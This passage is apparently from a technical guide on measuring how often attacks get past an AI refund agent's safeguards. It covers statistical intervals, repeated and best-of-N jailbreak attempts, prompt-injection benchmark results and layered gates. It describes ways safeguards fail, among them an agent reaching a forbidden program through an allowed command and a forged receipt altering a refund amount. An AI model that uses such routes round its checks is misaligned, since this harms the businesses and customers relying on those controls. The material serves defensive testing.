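If the sample contains one bypass, the estimate is 10 + 970 × 1/200, or about 15. If it contains none, the judge may have missed a few bypasses, but probably not many. A judge that caught only 30% of real bypasses would have missed about 23 among the 970, and a sample of 200 would contain about five of them. This calculation requires a random sample, so the testers should count separately any transcripts chosen for looking suspicious.

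Human reviewers also make mistakes. When two reviewers independently read 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, they agreed 90% of the time on whether there was a defect. But one flagged 15 conversations and the other nine, with only eight in common. Two people should therefore read each apparent bypass without knowing the other's verdict, and a third should settle any disagreement. Where the testers wrote down the facts of the order, all 970 remaining attempts can be checked against the ledger within seconds, so the reviewers only need to read the cases this leaves unresolved.

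## Calculating the bypass rate and its uncertainty

The bypass rate is the number of bypasses reviewers have confirmed divided by the number of attempts. In the retailer's first test, 5 bypasses in 1,000 attempts gave a rate of 0.5%. Another 1,000 attacks from the same population might have produced 2 bypasses or 9, so the retailer also has to work out which true rates are consistent with the 5 it observed.

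### From a count to an interval

Suppose each attempt is an independent draw from the attack population, with the same probability *p* of ending in a bypass. The chance of exactly *x* bypasses in *n* attempts then follows the binomial distribution:

P(*x*) = [*n*! / (*x*! (*n* − *x*)!)] × *p*^*x* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *x*)

In 1934 C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson used this distribution to build an interval that excludes rates that fit the count badly. For five bypasses, the upper limit is the rate at which five or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the rate at which five or more would occur that rarely. For 5 in 1,000, the 95% interval runs from 0.16% to 1.16%.

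Statisticians call the interval exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself. The usual shortcut approximates that distribution with a bell curve and gives 0.06% to 0.94% for the same count, which leaves out some of the high rates that should worry the retailer most. If there are no bypasses, the shortcut gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the true bypass rate is certain to be zero.

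The 95% confidence level means that if the retailer repeated the whole test many times, at least 95% of the exact intervals would contain the true rate. Because the number of bypasses is always a whole number, the share is usually somewhat above 95%, and the interval is a little wider than necessary.

The width of the interval relative to the rate depends mostly on the number of bypasses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a harmful answer rate of 1 in 1,000, measured from 10,000 samples. The exact interval for those ten harmful answers runs from 0.048% to 0.18%. (The paper misprints the upper limit as a tenth of that, which is below the estimate.) Even with 10,000 samples, the upper limit is almost four times the lower one.

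The retailer only needs an upper limit for its claim, so the whole 5% chance of error can be assigned to that limit. For 5 bypasses in 1,000 attempts, the one-sided 95% limit is 1.05%, ten times the rate the retailer will tolerate.

### When a test finds no bypasses

If the true bypass rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* attempts without a bypass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

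(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 300 clean attempts, the limit is 0.99%. There is also a shortcut that needs no calculator. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so the limit is about 3/*n*. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

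The table gives the number of attempts needed for 95% confidence that the rate is below each limit.

| Bypasses found | Attempts needed for a rate below 1% | Attempts needed for a rate below 0.1% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 10,511 |

The smallest test that can support the retailer's 0.1% limit is 2,995 attempts with no bypasses, but a good system will often fail it. A system with a true bypass rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing. That chance rises to 57% if the retailer plans 10,511 attempts and allows up to five bypasses.

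The retailer has to choose a row before the test starts. If it planned 2,995 attempts but would extend the test to 4,742 after finding one bypass, a system with a true rate of exactly 0.1% would have two chances to pass, and its probability of passing would rise from 5% to about 7.6%.

These sample sizes also assume that the testers draw attacks in the proportions they expect in use. The six-family plan had 100 held-out attacks per family, although the retailer expects 45% of attacks to be plain requests with a false story. If all 600 attacks failed, the weighted bypass rate could be as high as 1.3%, because only 100 of them tested the most common family. If the 600 attacks were drawn in the expected proportions, the upper limit would be 0.5%.

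When there are some bypasses in each family, the retailer can estimate the standard error of the weighted rate from each family's expected share *w*, bypass rate *p* and number of attacks *n*:

Standard error = √ Σ *w*² *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*

For the early version, with its weighted rate of 4.5%, this gives a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points and an approximate 95% interval from 2.4% to 6.6%. That interval treats the expected shares as known, so the real uncertainty is larger.

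### Running the same attack again

Writing 3,000 different attacks takes a lot of work. A retailer might instead write 300 scripts and run each one ten times, since a language model can answer the same message differently each time. If none of the 3,000 runs ends in a bypass, the upper limit on the bypass rate is 0.1%, provided the runs are independent. But if a script that fails to get through once will always fail, the nine repeats add no information, and the limit is 1.0%, as it would be for 300 runs.

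Most cases lie somewhere between. Survey statisticians handle them with the design effect, the factor by which clustering reduces the useful sample size:

Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of runs per script, and *ρ* is the correlation between the results of two runs of the same script. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the effective number of independent attempts.

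| Correlation *ρ* | Design effect | Effective attempts | Upper limit with no bypass |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1,579 | 0.19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 545 | 0.55% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 300 | 1.0% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the retailer would need about 16,500 runs to support its 0.1% limit, that is, about 1,650 scripts run ten times each.

The retailer can't estimate the correlation from a test with no bypasses, because every run has the same result. It could estimate it by running each script several times against the early version, which does fail, but a stronger version may fail in a different pattern.

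The formula is also an approximation. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed model, the beta-binomial, in which each target has its own success probability drawn from a beta distribution. For the 300 scripts with a correlation of 0.5, that model gives an upper limit of about 0.34%, compared with 0.55% from the design effect. Without evidence for either, the retailer would be safer counting scripts and reporting 1.0%.

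*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a paper on repeated jailbreak attempts, recommends checking whether repeats add anything by dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of tries. In its main experiments the result was between 0.97 and 1.00. A value near zero shows that the model keeps giving the same answer. A value near 1 is weaker evidence that the repeats add something, because a model can word its refusals differently and still never come close to complying.

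Rewording a request usually reveals more than rerunning it. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, much as different users might. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated chance of a harmful answer to the original wording was about one in eight million, so a thousand runs would almost certainly have produced none. With the worst rewording, the estimated chance was 28%.

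Even a small correlation can widen the interval substantially when there are many tries per target. Anthropic tested its browser extension with an adaptive attacker that had 100 tries in each simulated environment. With improved safeguards, 1.4% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. Each rate in the published chart comes from about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. If the 1.4% came from 2,200 independent attempts, the interval would be about 1.0% to 2.0%. If the attacker used all 100 tries in each environment and the correlation was 0.05, the design effect would be almost 6, and the interval would widen to roughly 0.5% to 3%.

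### Moving the gate's threshold

The retailer also has to show that the gate blocks no more than 1% of honest requests, and the same arithmetic applies. With a sample of 2,000 honest requests, the one-sided upper limit on the block rate stays below 1% only if the gate blocks 12 or fewer.

Many gates give each item a suspicion score and block it if the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold blocks more harmful payments but also more honest ones. The figures below are invented, but the row for a threshold of 0.5 matches the retailer's first test.

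| Block scores above | Misses among 200 harmful payments | False alarms among 2,000 honest requests |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 60 (30%) | 6 (0.3%) |
| 0.7 | 36 (18%) | 12 (0.6%) |
| 0.5 | 20 (10%) | 40 (2%) |
| 0.3 | 8 (4%) | 160 (8%) |

Of the settings that meet the limit on false alarms, 0.7 misses the fewest harmful payments. Compared with 0.5, it blocks 60 honest customers a day instead of 200, but lets through 36 harmful payments instead of 20. If the hard rule still allowed a quarter of those, the test would end with nine bypasses instead of five. The retailer can't meet both of its limits by changing this gate's threshold, so it needs a better gate or another way to stop small refunds it doesn't owe.

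To compare two gates, the retailer should set each one's threshold to give the same false alarm rate and then compare their miss rates. A summary such as the AUC is less suitable because it covers every possible threshold, including many that would block far too many honest customers. The retailer should choose the threshold using practice data. If it tries several thresholds on the held-out set and reports the best result, the reported miss rate will tend to be too low, and the interval around it won't account for the choice.

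### From one try to many

The average bypass rate per attempt isn't enough to calculate how many targets an attacker can breach with repeated attempts. The probability of at least one bypass in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, but this formula applies to one target at a time, and an average *p* doesn't show how much the targets differ.

If the average success rate is 1% per try and all targets are equally weak, attacks will succeed against 63% of targets within 100 tries. If attacks have a 50% chance per try against one target in fifty and never succeed against the rest, the average is still 1%, but they will succeed against only about 2% of targets, nearly all within the first few tries.

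If tries are independent, the share of targets breached at a given average rate is highest when every target has the same chance of being breached. The retailer can therefore use this case as a cautious upper limit. At an average of 0.1% per conversation, at most about 2% of orders would be breached within 20 conversations. The limit doesn't hold for attackers who learn, because their chance of success rises from one conversation to the next.

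Published results lie between the two extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports prompt-injection results from a Gray Swan benchmark.

| Tries allowed | Measured success rate | Rate if all targets were equally weak |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The two rates are close at 10 tries but far apart at 100. By then the attacks have presumably breached most of the weak targets, so those that remain are harder to breach.

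VentureBeat gives similar figures for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operates a computer through the screen. Without safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% for one try and 78.6% within 200, although the formula predicts nearly 100% well before then. With safeguards, it was 57.1% within 200 tries. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded within 200 tries, even without safeguards. The retailer therefore can't use a curve measured on another kind of task.

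### Forecasting large numbers of tries from small ones

Testing every order thousands of times is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the results from fewer tries. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) describes an early attempt. Its attack repeats a request with random variations until one succeeds. The success rate after *N* tries roughly followed a power law:

−log(success rate) = *a* × *N*^(−*b*)

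The researchers fitted *a* and *b* to small tests and used them to forecast results with ten times as many tries. For some models, such as GPT-4o, the measured rates appeared to rise faster than the law predicts, which would make a forecast understate the defender's risk.

Feng and colleagues explain the shape of the curve by how much targets differ. They estimate the distribution of success probabilities across harmful requests from a small number of tries, *n*, and then predict the share breached after *N* tries:

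Share breached after *N* ≈ 1 − (1 − share breached after *n*) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*

The number *α*, which comes from the fitted beta distribution, describes how many requests have success probabilities close to zero. A small *α* means there are many such requests, and because they are the ones left after many tries, the remaining share shrinks slowly.

Tests of the method covered 159 requests, three attacks, two models and two judges. Its predictions for 1,000 tries, based on 100 tries per request, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The obvious alternative, putting each request's measured success rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, was off by 12.04 points. It gives a zero chance of success to any request that failed on all of the first 100 tries. In one case, the measured rate at 1,000 tries was 92.6%, the obvious method predicted 77.2% and the new one predicted 89.4%.

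These results give the retailer two reasons to be cautious. The new method's predictions were too low in nine of the twelve combinations, by up to 6 points. In every combination, the attacks eventually succeeded on at least 72% of requests, so the test doesn't show how well the method works on a system that almost never fails.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the success rate follows a power law whose exponent drifts as the number of tries grows, rather than a fixed one. Biroli's model assumes fewer extremely hard requests than a beta distribution implies. Biroli fitted three methods to results for at most 100 random variations of each request and compared their predictions with results for up to 10,000 variations, using two small open models and different ways of judging the answers. The fit of Biroli's own model used 300 answers to each variation, while the larger run drew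 only one. The table shows the typical error in the predicted share of requests still unbroken.

| Method | Predicted share wrong by a factor of |
|---|---:|
| Biroli's model | 1.05 to 1.2 |
| Beta distribution, as in Feng and colleagues | 1.3 to 2 |
| Fixed power law | 1.4 to 20 |

Biroli also found that a limited set of requests can distort the end of the curve. Once an attack has succeeded on nearly all of them, the last part of the curve depends on the single hardest request, so a sudden change there may be weak evidence about the model in general. The experiments used 400 harmful requests. Every try was independent of the others, so the method doesn't cover an attacker who reads a refusal and then writes a better story.

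### Forecasting the worst request

A test can also be too small because it contains too few different requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how dangerous the worst of many thousands of requests will be, using a test of a few hundred. They first estimate each test request's probability *p* of producing the harmful behaviour, which can be above zero even if no harmful answer has appeared. They then convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. The points often lie close to a straight line, which they extend to forecast the scores of rarer requests.

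The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time, across tests of 100 to 1,000 requests and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. When a test of 900 requests was used to forecast misuse across 90,000, that share was 86%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Accuracy within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether to investigate further, but too coarse for checking a limit of 0.1%. Jones and colleagues also assume that attackers don't adapt and that requests in deployment come from the same distribution as the test requests. To save computing, they measured the probability of one particular harmful output in most of their experiments.

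Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested this forecast in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, using real user prompts labeled "toxic". They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was off by a factor of about 63 (1.8 orders of magnitude).

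Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors partly to rare kinds of input that are missing from the test. Suppose one hostile customer in 5,000 writes in a language that the retailer's gate handles badly. A test of 1,000 conversations has an 82% chance of including none of these customers, but the retailer can expect about two of them among its 10,000 hostile conversations a year. A line fitted to conversations without these customers contains no information about them.

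Rare answers to a known request are easier to measure. Angell and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak. It answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave its most likely reply, but 74.0% at least once in 10,000 random samples. To use fewer samples, the researchers built a less safe version of each model they tested, collected its harmful answers, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to give it. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for similar accuracy and could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The technique requires access to the model's weights, which a retailer that rents its model doesn't have.

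The retailer doesn't need to extrapolate the number of tries to support its own claim. It can give automated attackers the full 20 conversations on each order and report the share of orders lost after 1, 5, 10 and 20. Forecasts beyond 20 conversations could help it decide when to lock an account, but shouldn't be the basis for a pass.

### Estimating how many attacks come from unseen families

The missing customers in the last example belong to a group the testers never sampled. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good faced a similar problem while breaking German ciphers during the Second World War. Their solution roughly estimates what a sample has missed.

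The retailer would collect attack attempts, for example through a bug bounty, and sort them into families. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next attempt belongs to an unseen family is:

Chance of an unseen family ≈ families seen exactly once / number of attempts

This works because if we remove one attempt at random from the collection, its family is missing from the rest only when that family appeared exactly once. The share of attempts that would have been new to the rest is therefore the number of families seen once divided by the number of attempts.

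Suppose the bounty produces 500 attempts in 30 families, and ten of the families appear only once. The estimated chance that the next attempt comes from an unseen family is 10/500, or 2%. If every such attempt succeeded, they would add 2 percentage points to the bypass rate, twenty times the retailer's limit. Most will probably fail, but the retailer has no test results for them. The retailer could also apply the formula only to successful attempts, to estimate the chance that the next bypass comes from a family it hasn't seen succeed.

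The estimate depends on how the testers define a family. If they split one family into many narrow ones, more of them will appear only once and the estimate will rise. The estimate is also less reliable if the attempts aren't independent. If one participant submits the same idea 50 times, the repeats raise the number of attempts but don't show what other people might try, so it may be better for the retailer to count each person's use of a family once.

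A more serious problem is that Good–Turing assumes future attacks come from the same distribution as the sample. Bug bounties reward new ideas, so a sample from one probably overstates how common unseen families are among ordinary dishonest customers. After release, the estimate can instead be too low, because someone may publish a new method, and a family that made up none of last month's attacks could make up half of next month's.

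### Attacks outside the sampled population

These intervals measure only the error from testing a limited number of attacks from one population, so they don't cover attacks that could never have entered the sample. If the retailer's testers write only in English, 2,995 attempts without a bypass support an upper limit of 0.1% on the bypass rate for English attacks like theirs, but no limit for attacks in Vietnamese.

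*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often random prompts from a precisely defined distribution cause a model to produce extremely long or repetitive output. The estimates vary considerably with the distribution, and the paper cautions against reading them as rates for real use. Automated red-teaming has a related problem, because it concentrates on prompts that work and so, in the paper's words, "forfeits the probabilistic interpretation". The retailer can still put an interval around the share of independent attacker runs that succeed, but that interval applies only to that attacker with that budget.

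After 6,000 attempts to attack one AI assistant had failed, Willison (2026) wrote that this offered no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. The zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of 0.05% on the bypass rate for 6,000 independent attempts. That limit applies to more attempts by the same kinds of people, not to the more sophisticated attacker Willison was worried about.

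Anthropic's two Gray Swan attackers had success rates of 2.68% and 90.93% on the same scenarios. If the weaker attacker had used all 8,000 tries it was allowed, and the tries had been independent, the 95% interval for its success rate would run from about 2.3% to 3.1%. Running it for longer would have narrowed that interval without showing that another attacker could succeed far more often.

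## Testing the deterministic backstop and joining the layers

The retailer's hard rule always gives the same answer to the same request, so testers learn no more from running a request a hundred times than from running it once. They still have to test the rule, because it may be wrong, incomplete or misconfigured. Money may also leave by a path that bypasses the rule, or the payment code may go ahead without checking it when a component times out.

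### How a fixed rule fails

A customer who obtains twenty refunds of $499 collects $9,980 without breaking the $500 cap on a single refund. Testers can find this gap only if someone has written down the intended limit as an outcome, such as that no customer receives more than $500 in a month without an employee's approval. A running total of each customer's refunds can enforce that limit, but it needs tests of its own. Two payments that arrive in the same second might both be checked against the old total, and a customer with three accounts might have three totals.

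A rule can also exist but be switched off. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 coding agent harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools and authorise its actions, for ten kinds of security mechanism. The researchers confirmed that the mechanism existed in 205 of the 400 pairs of harness and mechanism, but in 109 of those it was off until a user turned it on. Of the 31 harnesses with a read-only mode, 30 left it off by default. For another 112 pairs, the researchers could not establish whether the mechanism existed or how the vendor had set it. A retailer that buys its agent should therefore check the settings of its deployed system.

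Time-outs are easy to overlook because they don't usually occur in normal tests. If the service that keeps the running total stops answering, the payment code can either refuse the payment (failing closed) or send it unchecked (failing open). A developer may choose to fail open so that customers don't have to wait, or may do it by accident, by writing an error handler that records the fault and continues. An attacker who can overload the service can cause this otherwise rare fault whenever they want a refund.

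### Testing the rule

The testers start by listing every path by which money can leave. It is better to build this list from the payment provider's information than from design documents, which describe only the paths the developers had in mind. The testers ask the provider for every password and key that can move money, then trace each one to the person or system that uses it.

| Path | What the testers check |
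|---|---|
| The refund tool | Does every call reach the rule? |
| The job that retries failed payments | Does a retry go through the rule again, and can one refund go out twice? |
| Store credit and gift cards | Do they count towards the limit? |
| The staff screen for manual refunds | Can the agent's account open it? |
| The payment provider's own website | Does the agent hold a working password? |

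The testers next try inputs at the rule's edges. For the cap, these include $499.99, $500.00 and $500.01, as well as zero, a negative amount, a missing amount and an amount in another currency. For the list of accounts on file, the testers try an account the customer added a minute ago, one the customer has removed and one that belongs to somebody else. For a running total, the edges depend on the order and timing of payments, so the testers send some payments that reach the limit exactly, some that exceed it by a cent and some that arrive together. A program can generate thousands of these cases and run them again whenever anyone changes the rule.

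*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this work. Its program takes a template, such as a ban on operations above a certain limit, and turns it into a rule for a particular tool, such as a $500 limit on transfers. It also attaches code that checks the rule. A language model writes requests intended to obey or break the rule, and an agent that has not seen the rule proposes a tool call in response. The program executes each call from the same starting state and records what happened. The label depends on the call the agent proposed, since this may differ from what the request asked for.

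The final tests contain 1,374 episodes, half of them violations. Every violation uses a tool the agent is allowed to use, so a guard that checked only the tool's name would miss them all. An agent with the policy in its own prompt still carried out a forbidden call in 14.8% of the violation episodes in the main test set. A guard model trained for ten rounds let through 8.2% of those violations and blocked 7.5% of the harmless episodes.

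Shang and colleagues intend the guard for policies that nobody has turned into code, and they did not compare it with complete rule checks. The retailer has no reason to accept a miss rate of 8% for a $500 cap. Like the cap, their test set covers only violations that are visible in a single call, so twenty payments of $499 would all count as compliant. The retailer has to write its own tests for sequences of calls.

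The testers then switch components off one at a time, including the order database, the running total, the gate and the rule's settings file. They also slow each component until it times out, and restart it while a payment is in progress. No money should leave in any of these tests. Failing closed also makes honest customers wait, so the retailer should count the refunds that each fault delays.

The testers judge the results by the payments themselves, as they do when scoring attacks, so they check the payment provider's test account rather than rely on the rule's log. Comparing the account with the log also reveals payment paths the rule doesn't cover, because a payment with no matching decision in the log must have bypassed the rule.

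### Fixed rules switched on and off

A tester can measure what a rule contributes by running the same attacks with and without it. Zhu and colleagues did this for nine of their ten mechanisms in six coding agents, using 23 programming tasks with misleading instructions planted in the files and services the agents consulted. Every agent used the same model, GLM-5.2, and the researchers scheduled ten runs for each combination of task, agent and setting, for a total of 2,500. They determined whether an attack had worked by checking files, databases and the servers that would have received stolen data. For six of the mechanisms, the table shows the share of checks that found the attacker's intended effect and the share that found the user's task done properly.

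| Mechanism | Attack effects, off → on | Task checks passed, off → on |
|---|---:|---:|
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Limits on which files the agent can change | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Approval of actions by a second model | 95.6% → 29.2% | 95.4% → 77.1% |

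The averages don't show how much the products differed. Four agents could run with or without limits on files. The limits stopped every attack effect in two of them, but at least 90% of the effects still occurred in the other two. The feature has the same name in all four, so a retailer could not have told from a list of guardrails which agents' limits worked.

The list of allowed commands left half of the attack effects in place. In one run, the list worked as written and blocked the agent from starting a forbidden program directly, but the agent then reached the same program through an allowed command. In another run, the agent finished the same task without that program, so the task did not require it.

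A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent has stopped working. The agent Gemini CLI did not start in any of the 40 runs where the researchers had marked the project as untrusted. No attack succeeded, and the agent completed none of its tasks.

These percentages include partial successes, so they are not bypass rates as the retailer defines them. Each run had several checks, and a run in which one of three attack effects occurred counts as a third of a success. The benchmark has only two to four tasks for each mechanism, and its attackers did not adapt, so the differences between settings are more useful than the rates.

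### What a proof gives and what sampling gives

A proof covers every input that fits its description of the system, including inputs no tester thought of. Sampling tests the real system, including the parts the description leaves out, but only on the inputs someone tried. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses both and keeps the two kinds of result separate.

In this July 2026 design, every input arrives through a channel with a fixed level of trust. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and web pages. Labeling a web page as operator instructions does not raise its level, because the level depends only on the channel. When the system combines inputs, the result takes the lowest of their levels. A fixed program, the monitor, chooses the operation from the most trusted input and permits an outside action only if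 the inputs that control it have a high enough level. The language model writes text and has no authority to act.

Because there are only a few levels, a program can check every combination up to a certain size. Shkolnikov checked 8,729 configurations and found none in which a less trusted input changed the operation or authorised an action. This result extends to any number of inputs, because adding an input can lower a combination's level but never raise it.

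Adaptive attackers also made 12 attempts to get an action authorised, and none succeeded. By the formula for tests without failures, 12 independent attempts support an upper limit of only about 22% on the attackers' success rate. The evidence for the claim is therefore mainly the proof and the enumeration, and the 12 attempts are a small check that the running program behaves as the proof describes.

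No such proof exists for the text that the model writes. To protect that text, the model strips instructions out of untrusted material and is then told how far to trust what remains. On new examples of a fixed set of attacks, this raised the share that the system resisted from 27% to 94%. Against attackers who adapted, it resisted 87% of 30 scenarios (95% interval: 70% to 95%), so the test was too small to establish how much adaptation helped the attackers. Shkolnikov also ran the attacks on behalf of the system's designer, and describes a defence that its creators could not break as "only a floor".

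### Examining the proof's assumptions

The proof assumes that the operator, the monitor and the program that carries out actions are all uncompromised, and that every input gets the right label when it arrives. If an employee pastes a customer's email into the operator's instructions, the system treats the email as trusted. If the developers apply the levels incorrectly in the code, or leave a second route to the payment provider, the proof still holds for the design but doesn't cover the system as built. Testers can check these assumptions by listing paths and switching off components.

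The property that Shkolnikov proved also differs from the one the retailer needs. Almost every refund starts with a request from a customer, who is not a trusted party. If an operator has to approve each payment, refunds are no longer automated. Suppose the retailer instead lets customers' requests trigger refunds up to $500. A proof could show that no web page or receipt can start a payment, but a customer who lies about a parcel could still start one, because customers' requests are allowed to. The design also lets an authorised operation use untrusted material, so a forged receipt might still influence the amount.

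CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) deals with part of this last problem. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one language model plans the work and never reads untrusted content. A second model reads that content and extracts values from it, but cannot give the planning model instructions. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan and labels each value with where it came from and what the system may do with it. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies policies written as Python functions.

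An instruction hidden in a receipt therefore cannot add a payment to the plan, but it can still change a value, for instance by making the second model report a price of $300 instead of $30. Only a policy can stop that, perhaps by requiring the refund amount to come from the order record. Without that policy, the retailer loses $270 even though the design works as intended. Shkolnikov also notes that CaMeL's guarantee covers the agent's tool calls, not everything the model reads.

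Tests suggest that this separation stops most attacks of this kind but makes the system somewhat less useful. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found CaMeL considerably more secure than three simpler defences on AgentDojo, with a fairly modest loss of completed tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL with several newer models on the same simulated workplaces, and attack success stayed below 7%, compared with 50.4% for an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash on one of the two sets of attacks. Some attacks still succeeded, which is a reason to keep testing the system even though its design comes with a proof.

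### From separate layers to one rate

Suppose the retailer has measured three things about its harmful actions. Ten per cent never reach the gate, so coverage is 90%. The gate misses 5% of those that do reach it. The backstop lets through 20% of everything that remains, whichever way it came. The share of harmful actions that succeed is then:

End-to-end rate = (uncovered share + coverage × gate's miss rate) × share that passes the backstop

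With these figures, the share of harmful actions that get through is (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) × 0.20 = 0.029, or 2.9%. Of every 1,000 harmful actions, 100 bypass the gate and another 45 pass through it. The backstop stops 116 of these 145, and the remaining 29 get through.

| Change | End-to-end rate |
|---|---:|
| None | 2.9% |
| Halve the gate's miss rate, to 2.5% | 2.45% |
| Make the gate perfect | 2.0% |
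| Halve the uncovered share, to 5% | 1.95% |
| Halve the share that passes the backstop, to 10% | 1.45% |

For the retailer, halving the uncovered share by finding half of the missing paths would improve safety more than making the gate perfect. Halving the uncovered share helps more than halving the gate's miss rate whenever the uncovered share is the larger of the two. A stricter backstop would help the retailer even more, but not against small refunds that the customer is not owed.

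The calculation assumes that actions which avoid the gate still meet the backstop. If the agent makes those payments with a password for the payment provider's website, they avoid both layers. The rate is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.20, or 10.9%, nearly all of it from the uncovered actions. The retailer should work out which layers each path avoids before using any formula.

The 2.9% figure is also a rate per harmful action, while the retailer's claim is about attempts. In the first test, the agent proposed a harmful payment in 20% of attempts. If the share were the same here, the bypass rate per attempt would be 20% of 2.9%, or about 0.6%, still nearly six times the tolerated rate.

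### Why miss rates cannot simply be multiplied

The formula multiplies the gate's miss rate by the share that passes the backstop. This is correct only if the retailer measured the backstop on the actions that reached it. The actions a gate misses are not a random sample, and they may also be harder than average for a second layer to catch.

Multiplying two gates' overall miss rates can understate how often both miss, because attacks vary in difficulty. Suppose each gate misses 41% of the hardest tenth of attacks and 1% of the rest, which is 5% overall, and the two gates err independently on any given attack. Both then miss about 1.7% of attacks, while the retailer, multiplying the overall rates, expects 0.25%.

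| Attacks | Share of all attacks | Missed by each gate | Missed by both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hard | 10% | 41% | 16.8% |
| Other | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| All | 100% | 5% | 1.7% |

Together, the gates miss about 1.7% of attacks, nearly seven times the expected rate. Of the attacks that the first gate misses, 82% come from the hard tenth, so the second gate misses about 34% of what reaches it. Multiplying the first gate's 5% miss rate by this 34% gives the 1.7%. The second gate is still worth having because it reduces misses by about two-thirds, but the retailer had expected 95%. An attacker who discovers which attacks are hard and uses only those will get past both gates 17% of the time.

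Software engineers met this problem long before language models. In the 1970s and 1980s, they hoped to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this might work less well than expected. They considered the share of all possible versions that would fail on a given input, which can be written *θ*. Two versions chosen at random both fail on that input with probability *θ*². Averaged over all inputs, the result is:

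Chance that both fail = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The first term is the joint failure rate obtained by multiplying the individual failure rates. The second is the excess over that rate, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. In the example with two gates, the first term is 0.25% and the second is 1.44%. Low average failure rates do not remove the excess, because it depends on how much difficulty varies across inputs.

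Eckhardt and Lee illustrated the size of the effect with invented but plausible figures, in which an average version failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. If versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would cut the failure rate by a factor of more than 100,000. In their model, the factor was about 100, and getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 versions instead of the five needed under independence.

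*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption on real programs. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked separately, from the same specification, and each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested thoroughly.

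Six of the versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases. Given their individual failure rates, we would expect about 127 such cases if the versions had failed independently. On two cases, eight versions failed together.

Some of the shared faults came from a natural mistake about a difficult part of the problem. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot one of the two ways this can happen. As a result, one version failed 231 times and another only 37 times, but the first failed every time the second did. Versions from both universities shared faults, so separate teachers and different computers had not prevented the problem.

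Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this application and did not argue that using several versions is useless. The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Still, the experiment makes it hard to assume that two gates fail independently just because different people built them.

### How real stacks of gates behave

Layers of different kinds may share fewer weaknesses. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, compared 174 fixed text patterns with four language models that judged whether an agent's action should go ahead. Of 560 actions that the system should have blocked, the patterns missed 13.4% and one of the models missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, 1.4% of the actions would get past both, and 1.3% did. For two models that each missed 10.5%, the same calculation gives 1.1%, but 5.2% got past both.

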